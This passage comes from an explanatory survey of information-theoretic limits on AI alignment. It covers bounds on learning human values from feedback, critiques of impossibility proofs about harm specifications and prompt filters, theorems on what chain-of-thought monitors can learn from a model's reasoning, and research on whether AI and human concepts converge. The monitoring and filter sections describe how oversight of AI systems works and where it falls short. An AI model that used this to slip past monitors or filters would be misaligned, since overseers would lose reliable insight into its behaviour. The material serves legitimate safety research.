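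Let P be the probability that the guess is wrong. Someone who knows the right profile could remove the remaining uncertainty in two steps. They first tell the system whether its guess was right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it was wrong, they name the right profile among the other 1,023, which takes just under 10 bits. On average the two steps use at most 1 + 10P bits, and they have to cover all 6, so P is at least one half. For M equally likely profiles and I bits conveyed, the general rule is

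P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

This is only a minimum. A channel that outputs the right profile half the time, and a random wrong one otherwise, meets it exactly, conveying 4 bits. A noiseless message of four binary digits also conveys 4 bits, but it can only sort the profiles into 16 groups of 64, so the system would have to guess within a group and would be wrong 98% of the time.

### The alignment bottleneck

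Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, divides the channel into two stages. A person first uses their values to judge a particular case, then expresses that judgment as feedback, such as a click. The data-processing inequality implies that the feedback cannot contain more information about the person's values than either stage can transmit. Cao takes the smaller of the two limits as the capacity, C, and expects the first stage to be the usual bottleneck, because people have limited attention and tend to simplify problems.

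Cao's first bound is a minimum loss. It assumes a list of M value profiles, each with its own best action. Losses run from 0 to 1. An action costs at most ε if it fits the person's profile, and at least ε + Δ if it belongs to any other profile. The average loss is then at least

(ε + Δ) × [1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M]

which is Fano's minimum error rate multiplied by the cost of an error. With 1,024 profiles, 4 bits and a loss of 1 for every error, the minimum is 0.5. Reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 8 bits.

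The bound is weak when some errors add little to the loss. In one of Cao's examples, the task is to rank a list of items, and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Ten items have 3.6 million possible rankings, or 21.8 bits, but two rankings can differ in only one of the 45 pairs, so Δ is 1/45. With 4 bits, the bound guarantees only that at least 1.7% of pairs will be wrong, while a random ranking gets half of them wrong on average.

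The second bound is a maximum, in the same family as Xu and Raginsky's limit on generalization. Apart from a small allowance for bad luck, the loss on new data exceeds the loss in training by at most √(D/2m). Here m is the number of labels, and D is the divergence, in nats, of the trained system's distribution over parameters from one fixed before training. Cao shows that D is on average at most mC plus several other terms. But if D is as large as mC, the number of labels cancels out and leaves √(C/2). For labels that carry one bit each, the bound then allows a gap of 59 percentage points, however many labels there are. For 4 bits it allows more than 100, so it sets no limit. Capacity alone therefore guarantees very little, and a developer would need a separate way to show that D is small. Cao also acknowledges that the two bounds apply to the same loss only if the training data come from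 the same artificial mixture of profiles.

Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot lower the minimum loss. The formula for this loss does not include the number of labels, m, because of how Cao sets up the problem. Each label comes with a newly drawn value profile, and the system acts after seeing only that label, so it can never combine several labels about the same profile.

If the values stay the same from one label to the next, the information adds up. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a version of Fano's bound for this case, in which the minimum error rate falls as the total information grows. With 1,024 profiles, an error rate of 10% still requires at least 8 bits, but these could come from two labels of 4 bits each or 25 labels of 0.33 bits each. Cao's limit is therefore relevant to a system that must infer a new person's wishes from one brief signal, but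 not to one that learns stable values from a large dataset.

### What a comparison reveals

Collecting more labels helps only if they contain information about quality, and Xing argues that many contain very little. In Xing's model, the log odds that a person prefers one answer to another are

η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought, β is the attention they pay, and η is a habit or bias, such as favouring the first answer. If β and η are both zero, the labels are coin tosses. They have an entropy of one bit each, the most a label can have, and no information about which answer is better.

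When attention is low, the information in a label is proportional to β². If there is no bias and βΔ is 0.1, the better answer wins 52.5% of comparisons, and identifying it with a 5% error rate takes at least 325 independent labels. Halving the attention raises that minimum to about 1,300. The labels depend only on the product of β and Δ, so an even split can mean either that two answers are equally good or that one has a serious flaw that few people notice.

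More labels can make a developer more confident in a wrong ranking. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious only when it is compared with B. The majority is right about every pair. But the usual reward model, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a single score and predicts choices from the differences between scores. If all three pairs are equally common, it ranks B first, because B wins the most comparisons in total. The three majorities are enough to recover the right order, so the error isn't caused by the channel's limited capacity.

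Xing looked for this kind of misfit in 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on the website Chatbot Arena. Giving each model a single score could not fully explain the votes, but the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, and part of that loss was due to chance. The misfit could come from uneven attention or from combining votes from different people on different prompts.

Xing's figure of 0.33 bits comes from a more controlled experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried that much information about which bar was closer, but almost none about how much closer it was. The time people took to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. Developers could therefore learn more from the same comparisons by recording how long each one takes. But judging angles is much simpler than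 judging long answers, so the figures may not apply to both.

### Can a specification of harm be complete?

Other authors claim that some safety problems cannot be solved. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed impossibility theorems and found that some were too specific or relied on unstated assumptions. They concluded that the theorems based on logical deduction rule out a 100% guarantee of security, which does not rule out security that is good enough. Three arguments from 2025 have stronger conclusions, but each depends on a questionable premise.

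Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can fully capture harm, because what counts as harm is settled outside the specification. If O is the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and S is the specification, Young's theorem is

I(O;S) < H(O)

Since I(O;S) = H(O) − H(O|S), the inequality means only that H(O|S) is above zero, or that someone who knows the specification is still uncertain about some cases. That is what an incomplete specification means, so the formula only restates the claim, and proving it requires a separate argument.

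Young's proof sketch starts from the claim that harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would lack nothing, which contradicts this claim. But the claim assumes that information is missing, which is what Young needs to prove. A coin is external to a notebook that records its tosses, yet a full record S of the tosses O still has I(O;S) = H(O). Young would need to show that harm, unlike a coin toss, cannot be fully written down.

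Young's examples come closer to doing this. A hospital that can treat either five people with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries cannot simply "minimize harm", because people disagree about how to compare the two. Young calls the entropy of the different meanings people give a word its "semantic entropy", which is different from the quantity Farquhar and colleagues calculated from a model's answers. Young conjectures that if this entropy is above zero, no formal system can guarantee alignment. The supporting argument is that no specification can capture O because O has positive entropy, but the coin is again a counterexample. If three meanings of "harm" are equally common, 1.58 bits are enough to identify the one a particular person has in mind, and a developer could ask. If no fact settles which meaning is right, there is no true classification that the specification could fail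 to match.

Young also proposes the ratio I(O;S)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with H(O) estimated from how much people disagree. But H(O) would be one bit even if people agreed completely that exactly half of all cases are harmful. The ratio also ignores labels, the weakness Luce found in psychologists' measures, so a specification that labels every harmful case safe and every safe case harmful would score a perfect 1.

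Even a sound proof that the gap exists wouldn't show how large it is or how much harm it allows. Young acknowledges that doctors work without a complete definition of harm, but replies that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in more fields. This is a good reason to want a smaller gap, but it doesn't show that a small one is impossible. Young's advice that systems should recognize when they are uncertain about harm makes sense with or without the theorem. Young's later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, repeats the claim about harm but turns to safety limits that physical equipment enforces whatever the software does.

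### Storing the rules and checking the prompts

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five arguments that safe and highly capable AI is impossible. In the one based on information theory, Yao claims that safety consists of a huge number of independent, arbitrary rules, such as laws and cultural taboos. Since arbitrary rules cannot be compressed, Yao argues, no feasible network has enough space to store them all.

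Yao gives only a proof sketch and no figure for either quantity. A rough comparison does not support the claim. Morris and colleagues' estimate implies that a model with 8 billion parameters could store nearly three million pages of rules at 10,000 bits a page, though it needs much of this space for other knowledge. A system can also look up a law instead of memorizing it. Elsewhere in the paper, Yao describes safety as "a highly compressible concept", which contradicts the premise.

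A second theorem in this part of the paper counts possible behaviours. With four yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, there are 65,536 possible rules, and the number grows extremely fast with more inputs. If only one rule is safe, safe systems are very rare. But training doesn't pick rules at random. Sixteen labelled examples, one for each combination of inputs, identify the right rule exactly. A rare behaviour can also be easy to specify. Yao's example of the one safe rule, answering "no" to everything, takes only a few words to describe. The rarity also depends on the premise that only one rule is safe. If safety fixed the answer for just one of the 16 combinations, half the rules would be safe.

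Yao also assumes that a system is safe only if it is proven never to cause a catastrophe, whatever the input, and that society's tolerance for error shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful. One can accept that powerful systems need stricter standards without demanding proof about every input, which engineers do not provide for aircraft either.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses mathematical logic. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and concludes that whatever rules a company sets for blocking dangerous prompts, some dangerous prompts will get past them. The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

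1. Consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". It is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because there are only finitely many shorter programs and each outputs at most one prompt.
2. Suppose that a checker could prove this statement for some unacceptable prompt when n is a million. A program could then go through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs until it found a proof that the checker accepted, and output that prompt.
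3. This program needs little more than the checker and the number n, and writing down a million takes only 20 bits. Unless the checker itself is enormous, the whole program is shorter than a million bits. But it outputs x, so the statement it relied on is false.

A checker that accepts only true statements therefore cannot prove any statement of this kind once n is large enough. The argument is valid, but the statements it shows to be unprovable are about the length of programs. A filter has to establish that x is unacceptable, and the proof doesn't show that this is ever unprovable. The second step assumes that a program can go through the unacceptable prompts one by one, so the program must already have a way to recognize them.

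Simple filters also contradict Vassilev's conclusion. A filter lets nothing dangerous through if it blocks every prompt, or if it accepts only a hundred prompts that people have checked. Such filters are nearly useless, so the practical question is how many dangerous prompts get past a filter that still accepts most harmless ones, which companies can measure by testing. Vassilev recommends searching continually for new attacks and updating the rules, which is good advice whether or not the theorem applies.

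### Is capacity the real obstacle?

One reply to the arguments about narrow channels is that capacity limits what a system can learn from people but doesn't determine what it will learn. Two people who share no language won't understand each other even over an excellent telephone line. Similarly, the reward model in the three-answer example failed although the labels contained the right order. A developer might also know exactly what people want but have no reliable way to make a system pursue it. In either case, more feedback would not solve the problem. This reply assumes that the channel already carries enough information. If it doesn't, the developer has that problem as well, and Fano's minimum still holds.

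Another reply is that a system that already knows a lot about people needs fewer bits from them. Fano's calculation started from 1,024 equally likely profiles. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that one profile is 90% likely and the others share the remaining 10% equally. Its uncertainty is 1.5 bits instead of 10, and it will be right 90% of the time without any feedback by guessing that profile.

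*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) provides some evidence that adapting a trained language model to a task takes little further information. It measured the length of the program needed to do this. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the unadapted models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph, raised the score of one model with 32 billion parameters to 72.2%. For following instructions, the best results took about ten million bits, still far less than the terabytes of text used in the original training.

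People can check the answers to these tasks, and the experiments didn't test whether a few thousand bits can also specify what people value. The reply also depends on the model's prior probabilities being roughly right. If a model gives the true profile a probability of one in a million, a code based on those probabilities needs 20 bits to identify that profile, twice as many as if the model had assigned every profile the same probability. A model can also represent people's values accurately without acting on them.

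*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models alignment as rational agents communicating until they agree, and measures how much they have to communicate. It shows that the amount of communication can grow exponentially when there are exponentially many tasks or agents, even if all the agents start with the same beliefs. But this assumes that they have to agree on every task. If a few principles settled most tasks, agreeing on the principles might be enough.

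### What an overseer can learn from written reasoning

Oversight sends information in the other direction, from the system to a person or a monitoring program. The overseer may be less capable than the system, which creates a further limit. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, modelled agents with different amounts of memory. In one example, an agent with 16 memory states can distinguish 781 kinds of history, while an agent with one state can distinguish 289. If all the kinds are equally common, the first agent must send at least log₂(781/289), or about 1.4 bits, at each step. Below that rate, the second agent cannot always do what the first intends, whatever code they use. In tests with more structured behaviour, the required rate was up to 19 times lower than the rate calculated from such counts. Nobody knows how many memory states would represent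 a human overseer, and Nixon describes the applications to alignment as qualitative unless they follow directly from a theorem.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million, includes information theory among its research areas and is funding work on the theoretical limits of monitoring.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, asked how much this text can help a monitor. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the output, and Y the property of the output that the monitor wants to predict, such as whether a computer program contains a security flaw. They compared the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning with the best possible one that sees only the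 prompt, and proved that

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y;Z|X) measures, in nats, how much information the reasoning Z adds about Y beyond the prompt X. It equals the average KL divergence of the best predictions of Y made with the reasoning from the best predictions made without it. If this divergence is small, the two sets of predictions are nearly the same, so their accuracy cannot differ much.

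Suppose the prompt leaves an even chance of a flaw, and the reasoning contains a hint that is right 60% of the time. The reasoning then provides 0.020 nats of information about the flaw beyond what the prompt gives. The theorem limits the gain in accuracy to 20 percentage points, and the best monitor gains 10. With only two possible answers, a monitor that sees just the prompt can already be right at least half the time, so no gain can exceed 50 points. The theorem gives a tighter limit than this only when the information is below 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits.

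Reasoning must be informative about the output to help a monitor, but this is not enough. Anwar and colleagues split the information as follows:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The last term is information about the output that is unrelated to the property in question. If the reasoning is only about what to name the program's variables, it helps a monitor predict the output but not whether the output contains a flaw.

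Even relevant information may not raise accuracy. Suppose 10% of programs have flaws, and the reasoning divides the programs into two equal groups, one in which 20% have flaws and one in which none do. The reasoning then carries 0.11 bits about the flaws. "No flaw" is still the best guess in both groups, so accuracy stays at 90%. The information is still valuable, because an overseer who can inspect only half the programs can now find every flaw by inspecting the first group. Accuracy doesn't reflect this benefit because false alarms and missed flaws lower it equally.

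Real monitors do worse than the best possible one for two reasons. The first is an information gap, when the monitor cannot predict from the reasoning what the model will do. The second is elicitation error, when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it knew the output exactly. Someone reading a chemist's notes has an information gap if they cannot follow the shorthand, and makes an elicitation error if they can follow it but don't know which compounds are toxic. Anwar and colleagues measure both as KL divergences and prove that the loss in accuracy is at most the square root of twice their sum. If the information gap is 0.005 nats and the elicitation error is 0.015 nats, the monitor's accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below that of the best possible monitor.

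The information gap disappears when the monitor uses the same model as the system it watches, because both then assign the same probabilities to the output. Reducing the elicitation error requires a more capable monitor, more computing time or clearer instructions about what to look for. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models.

The information in the reasoning also depends on how developers train the model. Anwar and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that makes the output more predictable. This reward requires no labels for flaws or any other property. On a coding task, it raised the score for how fully the reasoning explains the answer, from 1.7 to 2.6 out of 4. But the reward targets I(O;Z|X), which can rise without the part about Y increasing, so developers still have to test whether monitors get better at finding the problems that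 matter.

The theorem covers only properties that depend on the prompt and the output, not properties of the model itself, such as whether it knows that it is being tested. For the properties it covers, a monitor with unlimited ability that sees the output would learn nothing more from the reasoning. Real monitors may still benefit, because a flaw that is hard to find in a thousand lines of code can be obvious from a sentence about how the code works. Mutual information doesn't measure how easy information is to use, so only tests with real monitors can show how much the reasoning helps.

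## Whether different minds form the same concepts

People instruct AI systems in ordinary words, and researchers who inspect a network describe what they find in the same words. Both depend on whether the system's concepts match human ones. If a system already has a concept close to what people mean by "harm", a few bits of instruction may be enough to point to it. If it has no such concept, developers would have to teach it first, and an inspector who searched the network for "harm" would find no match.

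Two minds can predict equally well without sharing concepts, because, as the philosopher W. V. Quine popularized, two theories can make the same predictions while differing completely in their internal structure. Yet people do seem to share concepts. As Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents*, babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have singled out the likely meanings before they heard it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has been trying since about 2020 to use information theory to explain this agreement.

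### What survives a long chain of steps

Wentworth (2021), in *The Telephone Theorem*, started from the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ what the nth player hears. Each player hears only the one before, so the data-processing inequality gives

I(M₀;M₁) ≥ I(M₀;M₂) ≥ I(M₀;M₃) ≥ …

If the first quantity is finite, the sequence has to level off, because mutual information cannot fall below zero, and after that each step loses almost nothing. Information disappears if later steps keep passing it on imperfectly. For example, a binary digit that goes through ten relays, each with an 11% chance of flipping it, arrives with only 0.005 bits of information about the original.

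Wentworth also proved that perfectly preserved information must be carried by a quantity that stays exactly the same from one step to the next. In the game, this could be the length of the message. In a sealed box of gas, the "messages" are the states of all the molecules at successive times. Collisions amplify tiny uncertainties until nobody can predict where a given molecule will be, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Physicists describe gases by these quantities or by equivalent ones, such as temperature, density and pressure. Wentworth believes that most human concepts likewise summarize information that matters at a distance.

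The match between steps may be exact only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to the length of a first piece, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a typical error of 1 cm per cut. The errors partly cancel in the average length of each generation. Each generation adds half as much variance to that average as the one before, so the average's typical error never exceeds 1 cm. If each piece were copied only once, the typical error would reach 4.5 cm after twenty generations and keep growing.

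One commenter called the theorem's mathematics "pretty tautological". On this reading, the theorem shows only that Mₙ matters for what it implies about M₀, and that these implications converge. The theorem also doesn't show that the surviving summary is small. For example, if a machine shuffles cards in a fixed, known way, all the information about their original order survives. Wentworth at first called it "basically proven" that distant parts of most physical systems depend on small summaries, but later conceded that this was too strong.

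### Natural latents

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model posits to explain what it observes, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ "natural" for two observed quantities, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent for anyone who knows Λ, so I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0. In other words, Λ accounts for all the dependence between them.
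- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂, so H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

One of their examples is a gas at thermal equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions. The molecules on the left give information about those on the right only because both portions have the same temperature. Other candidates fail one condition or the other:

| Candidate for Λ | Accounts for all dependence | Recoverable from each portion |
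|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Yes, very nearly |
| Temperature and the speed of one molecule on the left | Yes | No |
| Whether the gas is above 20 °C | No | Yes, very nearly |

The gas meets the conditions only approximately. A million atoms of a gas such as helium are enough to estimate room temperature to within about a quarter of a degree, so neither portion determines Λ if Λ is the temperature to the nearest hundredth of a degree. If Λ is instead rounded to the nearest ten degrees, the portions still share information that Λ leaves out. Rounding to an intermediate precision leaves some error in both conditions.

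### When one agent's concepts determine another's

Suppose that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that Alice has a latent variable A and Bob has a latent variable B, both of which satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure that B determines A, whatever B is, if and only if A is natural.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly:

1. Fix a value of B. X₁ and X₂ are then independent.
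2. Alice can calculate A from X₁ or from X₂, and the two results always agree.
3. Independent quantities can always agree only if they are constant. There is therefore only one possible value of A for each value of B.

Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable B, because each trivially satisfies mediation. For B to determine A in both cases, A must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If A and B are both natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in their labels.

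When the conditions hold approximately, the errors add up:

H(A|B) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|B) + H(A|X₁) + H(A|X₂)

For example, suppose Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Let A be the majority she recorded and B the coin's bias, with every value of B equally likely beforehand. The two batches are independent given B, so the first term is zero. The first batch determines A, so the second term is also zero. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about A. Someone who thinks in terms of the coin's bias can therefore work out Carol's result with at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

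A low average uncertainty can hide rare disagreements. If two yes-or-no concepts differ in one case in a thousand, knowing whether one applies may leave an average of only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the other does, however important the exceptional case is.

### Condensation

In 2025 Sam Eisenstat proposed a related theory, condensation, that starts from Shannon's coding problem. Shannon's codes keep the whole record short, but they can make its parts hard to reach. To read the last word of a text compressed by arithmetic coding, for example, a program has to decode everything before it. Eisenstat asked how to organize a record so that people can answer particular questions without retrieving all of it.

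An imaginary information desk has a shelf of notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of them. The score is the average amount of text fetched, and lower is better. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, and the amount fetched for a set of questions is the sum of the entropies of all the variables labelled with any of them. A refined score uses conditional entropies, because a notebook on fluid mechanics can be shorter if the clerk always fetches the one on differential equations with it.

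Suppose visitors ask about the weather in two towns. The regional weather takes 3 bits to describe, and each town's local weather takes 1 more.

| Arrangement | One town | Both towns |
|---|---|---|
| A single compressed notebook | 5 bits | 5 bits |
| A complete notebook for each town | 4 bits | 8 bits |
| One regional notebook and two local ones | 4 bits | 5 bits |

The last arrangement is the best possible, because the answers have an entropy of 4 bits for one town and 5 bits for both. Eisenstat calls a solution perfect if it reaches this limit for every set of questions. He proved that any two nearly perfect solutions for the same questions approximately correspond, so two people who organize the same material well will end up with similar concepts. Condensation also covers facts about only one town, which natural latents leave out.

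Sometimes no perfect solution exists. Suppose the three questions are how each of two fair coins landed and whether they matched. Any two answers determine the third, so the three together contain 2 bits. But no two answers have any information in common, so a shared notebook saves no space, and three separate notebooks contain 3 bits. The theory also doesn't account for the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks. It compares only solutions for the same list of questions, whereas a person and an AI system may need to answer different ones.

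### Objections and replies

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) reviewed Wentworth's program and found several gaps, one of which is that information theory does not account for how hard information is to use. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent variable were such a function of Alice's, his would determine hers in the sense of the theorem, but nobody could compute hers from his in practice. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and said it had become his main focus.

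Chan and colleagues also objected that the results depend on how one divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and the distance doesn't reveal the side. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which favours variables that describe one place at a time. Jenner was unconvinced, because physicists often find it reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. The 2025 theorem doesn't resolve this, since it assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations the same way.

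The theory also does not pick out single concepts. Both the speed and the temperature of a rotating gear can be recovered from many small patches of it, but so can any weighted sum of the two. The theorem identifies all the shared information together, without separating speed from temperature.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also reviewed the work in 2023, shared its aim. He argued that even a superintelligence could not predict a gas molecule's speed after a long time any better than by using the gas's energy, unless it knew the starting state in extreme detail. He hoped that concepts such as "window" would prove similarly unavoidable. But he found that one of Wentworth's central theorems applied only to infinitely many variables, whereas the world has finitely many windows. He also built an example in which the infinite case was not the limit of the finite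 ones. Wentworth and Lorell have since answered this objection for natural latents with a theorem that needs only two observed quantities and gives explicit error bounds.

Wentworth regards the general claim that many kinds of mind learn the same concepts as mainly empirical. Chan and colleagues worried that after three years he had still not published a major test of it. He replied that he had run small experiments on networks that recognize handwritten digits, and was looking for the right definitions before trying to build a defensible case.

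### Do both agents make the same predictions?

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the probabilities of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else, so the theorem can still apply to a subject that people and an AI system predict equally well. But the bound given above doesn't cover approximate agreement, and the guarantee can then fail. One difficulty is that rare cases can contain a lot of information. If two agents differ only in one case in a thousand, but that case involves 10,000 bits, their entropies can differ by ten bits.

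Training on different data can also lead to different predictions. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, studied which differences in the world a language model must represent to predict text as well as possible. Let W be the state of the world, C the preceding text, Y the next token and X the model's internal code for W. The lowest loss the model can reach with that code is

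H(Y|C,W) + I(Y;W|C,X)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model were given the state of the world. The second is the uncertainty added by giving different states the same code. It is zero exactly when the code merges only states that lead to the same predictions in the training contexts. The simplest optimal code merges all such states, even if telling them apart would matter after training.

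In one calculation, Dalla Riva used translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, treating the language of the text as the state of the world. As the set of contexts grew, the number of language groups that an optimal code had to distinguish rose from one to five.

Even when the training data contains a distinction, the pressure to learn it may be weak. Suppose two equally likely states lead to different next tokens in one context in a million, and to the same predictions everywhere else. Merging them raises the average loss by only a millionth of a bit. Dalla Riva predicts that a preference for simple codes will remove such distinctions first. A model and a person could therefore agree on almost all ordinary text and still lack a shared concept for an unusual danger.

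### Do separately trained networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts converge in practice.

The main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each picture, the experimenters found the ten other pictures with the closest lists, then checked how many of their captions were also among the ten closest to its own caption. Chance would give an overlap of about 1%. The overlap was higher for more capable language models.

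*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the size of a network can distort such comparisons. Measures that use all the distances at once give higher scores when the lists of numbers are longer, even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, repeated the measurement many times, and subtracted the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded.

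The correction reduced the correlation between language ability and a standard measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

Even the agreement on neighbours was coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures and captions. As the collection grew, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8% for one pair of vision and language models. With so many items, the nearest picture to a photograph of a car might show another car at the same angle, while the nearest caption might describe the same model of car. The overlap stayed stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest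 ten.

A larger collection makes the test stricter, because the ten nearest items are much closer together. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of the fall to this change of scale. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 35% to 62% in the larger collections, so finer agreement is possible. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, and didn't close the gap between pictures and text.

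Researchers still disagree about whether models converge on large-scale structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found the shortest set of links connecting all the items for each model, then compared these sets. More capable models shared more links, even after the correction for size, but agreed much less on the links' lengths. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.

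Shi and colleagues also found that the correction can remove or reverse a trend. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend kept its direction. The strong form of the hypothesis is therefore unproven, but the correction hasn't refuted it.

Two systems can have the same concepts even when the distances between items differ. Shi and colleagues proved for a simplified model that two networks with different training objectives can learn the same order of distances, from nearest to farthest, even though the distances themselves differ. Each item would then have the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

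These experiments compare networks with each other, not with people, and many of the networks learned from overlapping internet data. Shared neighbours don't show that two networks have the same latent variables, because the experiments didn't test for mediation or redundancy. A developer who relies on a model's concept of harm would have to compare the model's judgments with people's directly, especially in unusual cases where a mismatch would be harmful.
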